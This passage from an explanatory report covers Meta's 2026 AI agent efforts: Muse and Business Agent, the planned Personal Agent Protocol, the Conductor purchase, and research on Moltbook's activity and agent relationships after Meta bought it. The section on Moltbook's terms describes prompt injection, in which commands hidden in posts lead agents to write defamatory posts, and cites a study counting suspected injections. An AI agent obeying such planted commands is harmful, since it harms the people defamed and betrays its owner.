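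The fee also has to cover running the agent, which Osmonbekov calls expensive. Meta's capital spending reached almost $35 billion in the third quarter, $2.1 billion more than the cash its operations brought in.

### Whether Muse can deal with a merchant's agent

By early December Meta had not announced a working way for a shopper's Muse to deal directly with a merchant's Business Agent. Muse buys things by opening a shop's website and filling in the order form. Business Agent responds when a customer sends a message, and can reply only within 24 hours of the customer's latest message.

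On the October call, Li said Meta was developing a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. It would define how consumers' agents can deal securely with businesses' agents. Li expected the market to move "away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human".

In the birthday cake example, such a standard could put the nut-free condition and the $60 limit into fixed fields that both agents read the same way. The nut-free condition would then be less likely to be lost between the shopper's request and the bakery's order. Even with a shared format, Meta would still need some form of directory so that Muse could find bakeries.

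Meta already has much of a system for tying merchants' agents to their owners. A company on the Business Agent Platform needs a WhatsApp business account in good standing, a stated line of business and whatever verification Meta requires. This ties the agent to its owner more firmly than a Moltbook member's claim on X did. The agent also keeps running when its owner's laptop is closed.

Finding the right merchant is harder. At the June launch, Meta promised that people would soon be able to find businesses with an agent by typing their names into WhatsApp's search bar. That would help only customers who already know the name, and Moltbook had the same limitation.

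The present prices would also cause trouble. If Muse sent quote requests to twelve bakeries, and each exchange took four replies, the bakeries would pay Meta about $2 in total, although eleven would sell nothing. An agent could easily contact that many bakeries about one cake, which a person rarely does. This is a practical reason for Zuckerberg's plan to charge for results.

Merchants have other reasons to hesitate. Li acknowledged that adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. Osmonbekov pointed out that Meta would gain more influence over which sellers people discover.

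Meta has also let other companies' agents into part of the system. In September it released a connection that lets Claude, ChatGPT and the coding tools Codex and Cursor set up WhatsApp messaging for a business, according to Ammon News' *Meta now lets AI agents handle the boring parts of WhatsApp Business* (2026). Those agents work for the merchant's developers. It is still an open question whether a shopper's agent from OpenAI or Google will be able to use the new protocol on the same terms as Muse.

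### The purchase of Conductor

Conductor's customers are software engineers. Its app, launched in July 2025, runs several coding agents at once, including agents from Meta's rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. One agent might fix a bug while another writes tests and a third redesigns a page. Each works in its own copy of the project, so they don't overwrite each other's changes, and the engineer decides which changes to keep.

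Axios reported on 4 November that Meta had bought Conductor. Dina (2026) writes in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* that Meta confirmed the deal but did not disclose the price. Conductor's chief executive, Charlie Holtz, said the team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, work with Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, and have "something new" for users early in 2027.

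Conductor is closing its products in stages:

- **4 November:** it stopped accepting new users and made the paid features free for existing subscribers, who also get a refund.
- **13 November:** users of Conductor Cloud, the hosted version, could still read their work but no longer change it.
- **20 November:** Conductor Cloud was due to shut down, after which the company would start deleting its data.
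- **Early 2027:** the desktop app stops receiving new models and repairs for serious faults.

Meta had begun to compete for these customers before the deal. It launched its coding agent, Muse Code, in August. In July, Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta was building coding tools partly for its own engineers, and that it saw a large opportunity in selling them to others. Li had said that payments for other companies' AI were one reason Meta's expenses were rising. Better tools of its own could reduce those payments, though Li did not say how much of this spending was on coding.

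Engineers also tend to use whichever model codes best, and Muse Spark had been weak at coding in April. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) announced Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". Conductor's team knows how engineers combine and supervise models from different companies, and that experience would be useful to Meta even if Muse Code ran only on Meta's models. OpenAI was after the same customers. According to Dina, on the day the Conductor deal became public, OpenAI announced its purchase of Pierre Computer Company, whose software helps developers store and manage their code.

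Meta therefore kept buying startups for their teams after March, but for work it had already begun. It acquired Stilla three months after releasing Business Agent, and Conductor three months after Muse Code. By contrast, when it bought Moltbook, it had not announced an agent directory for the founders to work on. Conductor's users also learned within days when each product would close, whereas Vishal Shah had promised Moltbook's users only that they could keep using the site for now.

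## Moltbook under Meta's ownership, March to December 2026

Moltbook still appeared to be running in early December 2026, nine months after Meta agreed to buy it. Meta changed the rules within a week of announcing the deal, but by summer the site had almost stopped growing.

### New terms and new keys

Before the sale, Moltbook had five short rules, which made agents responsible for what they posted and asked owners to monitor their agents. By 16 March, the day Schlicht and Parr were due to start at Meta, Moltbook had replaced these rules with formal terms of service. The main clause makes owners "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do (Shapiro, 2026, *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*). It applies whether the agents "act autonomously or otherwise" (AIChief, *Moltbook's New AI Rules*). The terms also set a minimum age of 13 and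 tell users not to rely on what agents write.

Under the clause, an owner is responsible for a defamatory post by their agent even if the agent was obeying a command that another member had hidden in a post, an attack known as prompt injection. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,247 suspected prompt injections by 1,746 agents between the launch and 14 April. The researchers searched for set phrases and pieces of code, so the count probably includes some harmless technical posts and misses attacks with unusual wording.

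The terms also do little to help a stranger whom an agent has harmed, because they are a contract between the owner and Moltbook. Moltbook still identified owners through X, and DigitalToday reports that an X account remained the only way to sign up after the sale. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* describes a privacy policy under which X gives Moltbook the owner's username, display name, picture and email address, none of which has to contain a legal name.

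Claw Times, a minor news site, reports that Moltbook also cancelled all older API keys on 16 March. Owners had to accept the new terms and complete a human verification before their agents could return. A user on X described the same reset a day later. Posting should then have dropped until owners acted, but Gautam and colleagues, whose software checked for new posts every two minutes, saw no break in activity around the date of the sale. Daily totals varied between about 12,000 and 35,000 posts, however, so a short dip could have gone unnoticed.

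It is unclear whether Meta changed the site's riskiest feature, the instructions that agents regularly fetch and follow. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined how much control these instructions give the site's owner by comparing 41 archived copies of Moltbook's pages with agents' behaviour up to 9 March, the day before the sale. They identified six changes to the instructions. Agents responded immediately to a new limit or a new step in their checklist, but ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook added it to the checklist. Daily posts fell by half after Moltbook redesigned the checklist at the start of March.

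Other events in the same weeks, such as spam, may explain part of these shifts. One edit also made the site more practical as a directory by changing how often agents are told to visit. The instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote say every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. Two agents on the new schedule could complete a private message request and a first message within an hour, which could take up to eight hours on the old one.

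### Registered, verified and active agents

Moltbook's homepage showed these totals in the spring:

| Date | Registered agents | "Human-verified" agents | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 2,888,068 | 204,940 | 7.1% |
| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 | 7.1% |

The site gained about 7,800 registrations in those 38 days, compared with roughly 1.3 million between early February and the sale. If the March reset happened as reported, the total must also include many agents whose keys no longer work, because the total never fell.

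For a directory, the number of verified entries matters more than the total. Someone whose agent is looking for a plumber needs to know who is responsible for the booking, and about 13 in 14 of Moltbook's entries named nobody. Adding more such entries makes a directory worse because users have more to sort through and impostors are harder to spot. Unverified entries are also very easy to create, whereas each verified entry needs its own X account.

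Verification doesn't show that an agent is still in use. Three research teams, including Gautam and colleagues, counted the accounts that had ever posted or commented. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, by a second team, combines data collected in April, May and June. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) has the latest figures, based on posts and comments collected up to the end of July.

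| Study | Data up to | Posts | Accounts that had posted or commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | 14 April | 2,615,098 | 176,854 |
| *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* | 15 June | 3,030,047 | 181,585 |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 31 July | 3,251,763 | 183,565 |

The differences between the rows imply about 6,700 posts a day from mid-April to mid-June and 4,800 a day after that. In March and early April, the daily median was 20,421. These are rough estimates, because each team collected its own data and may have missed different posts. But Di Ciocco and colleagues found the same trend in their own data. Posting peaked in the site's second week and kept falling, while comments levelled off. The decline began a month before the sale, so Meta didn't start it.

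By the end of July, the number of accounts that had ever been active was only about 6% of the registered total. At least 23,000 verified agents had apparently never posted or commented. Silence isn't necessarily a fault in a directory, since a bakery's agent needs to reply only when a customer contacts it. But other agents can't tell from its profile whether it is waiting for customers or its owner has abandoned it.

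Most agents that did take part soon stopped. Di Ciocco and colleagues measured the time between each account's first and last activity. Tens of thousands of accounts lasted less than two weeks, while only hundreds lasted three months or more.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* comes closest to counting the members a directory could have used. Its researchers found 30,076 agents that had run on a regular schedule for at least 15 days. Of these, 2,525 had been active in at least four weeks and had an owner the researchers could identify through X, or about one in 1,150 of the agents registered in June. The researchers chose these conditions to study the agents' writing, so the figure leaves out useful agents that rarely post and includes some that may have since stopped.

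### Whether the agents form lasting connections

Agents on Moltbook had formed few lasting relationships when Meta bought it. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from before the sale. In 91.4% of the threads that received comments, the post's author never joined in, compared with about 60% to 70% on Reddit, by their figures. Where one agent had commented on another's posts or comments, the second had ever done the same in return in only 3.3% of cases, compared with the 22% to 60% they cite for human platforms.

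They also report that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone inactive by the end of the period. This overstates how many left for good, because they counted any agent that had been silent for more than two days, which would usually include one that posted once a week.

Gautam and colleagues found similarly few two-way contacts between the launch and 14 April, though they give no separate figure for the weeks under Meta. They put the share of returned contacts at 5.85%, but their counts of 1,774 mutual pairs and 127,238 one-way links give about 2.8%. Both figures are probably too low, because their archive has comments for only about a quarter of the posts that received any, and a missing comment can make a two-way exchange look one-sided.

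Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, during the first six months after Reddit let users create communities. This is fairer than a comparison with today's Reddit, though the sites' users and technology were very different. The researchers classified every group of three connected users by who commented on whom. Moltbook had more cases of one member commenting on two others who never answered, while Reddit had more two-way exchanges and chains of conversation. They analysed the comments from all six months together, so the result can't show whether conversations improved after Meta took over.

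There is some evidence of stronger ties. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,434 posts and 50,338 comments, using a language model to find comments that directly asked a post's author to respond. Where such requests appeared, the post's author was more likely to return and to have repeated exchanges with the same agent. The link remained after the researchers controlled for thread length, text length and submolt.

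That doesn't show that asking for a reply creates a relationship, since an owner who wants a sociable agent may instruct it to both ask and answer questions. The study also covers only threads with 5 to 150 comments from the site's first twelve days, so it can't identify ties that lasted for months. The measurement is also uncertain, because a simple keyword search found requests for a reply in 76% of threads, while the language model found them in only 13% to 16%, depending on how the researchers used it.

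Ting, Minetaki and colleagues were more optimistic in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026). They found that an average of 3.44 links separated any two agents and concluded that information could travel quickly across the site, but their other figures suggest otherwise. The average number of links per agent and the density of the network imply about 380 agents, which the researchers divided into 366 groups. Within each group, every agent could reach every other by following comments from sender to recipient. Nearly every agent was therefore in a group by itself, with no route for an answer to come back. The sample was small, and the researchers warn that the AI agent that collected it may have introduced errors.

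Finding a suitable partner would also have been difficult. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their description. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the content of submolts drifted further from their names over time. An agent looking for a plumber could therefore learn little from profiles or submolt names. Much of the traffic was also irrelevant to such a search, with two communities devoted to creating digital tokens accounting for 19% of all posts up to mid-April.

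Owners don't seem to have expected much practical help from the site. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, researchers interviewed 11 owners in July and August. All were men, eight had a technical background, and all described some wish to explore. The researchers chose many of them because their agents wrote unusually varied posts, so they don't represent all owners. Across the site, agents' posts became more repetitive over the weeks. Agents that avoided this tended to have owners who supplied distinctive material and stepped in when the writing became dull.

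Like the February studies, the later ones can't show how far agents act independently of their owners, as *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) both point out. Even when two accounts keep up a conversation, their owners may be keeping it going.

### The founders' work and links to Meta's products

There is no reliable public account of what Schlicht and Parr have worked on at Meta Superintelligence Labs or whether they are still there.

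Some evidence shows that Moltbook stayed separate from Meta's apps, at least for a time. Shapiro reported in March that Meta had not let people join with a Facebook or Instagram account. The researchers who interviewed agents' owners that summer found them through the X accounts on the agents' profiles, so Moltbook still publicly linked agents to people through a competitor's service. When Meta launched Muse in September, it said that nobody else's agent could reach a user's Muse, so agents could not contact one directly through Moltbook at that point.

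It is harder to tell whether Meta reused Moltbook's code or ideas. Meta's engineers could have copied Moltbook's identity tokens into an internal system, or drawn on its design when working on the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta was developing in October. Meta could also try to match the email addresses Moltbook receives from X with Facebook accounts. No public report indicates that Meta has done any of these things, but such work could easily go unreported.
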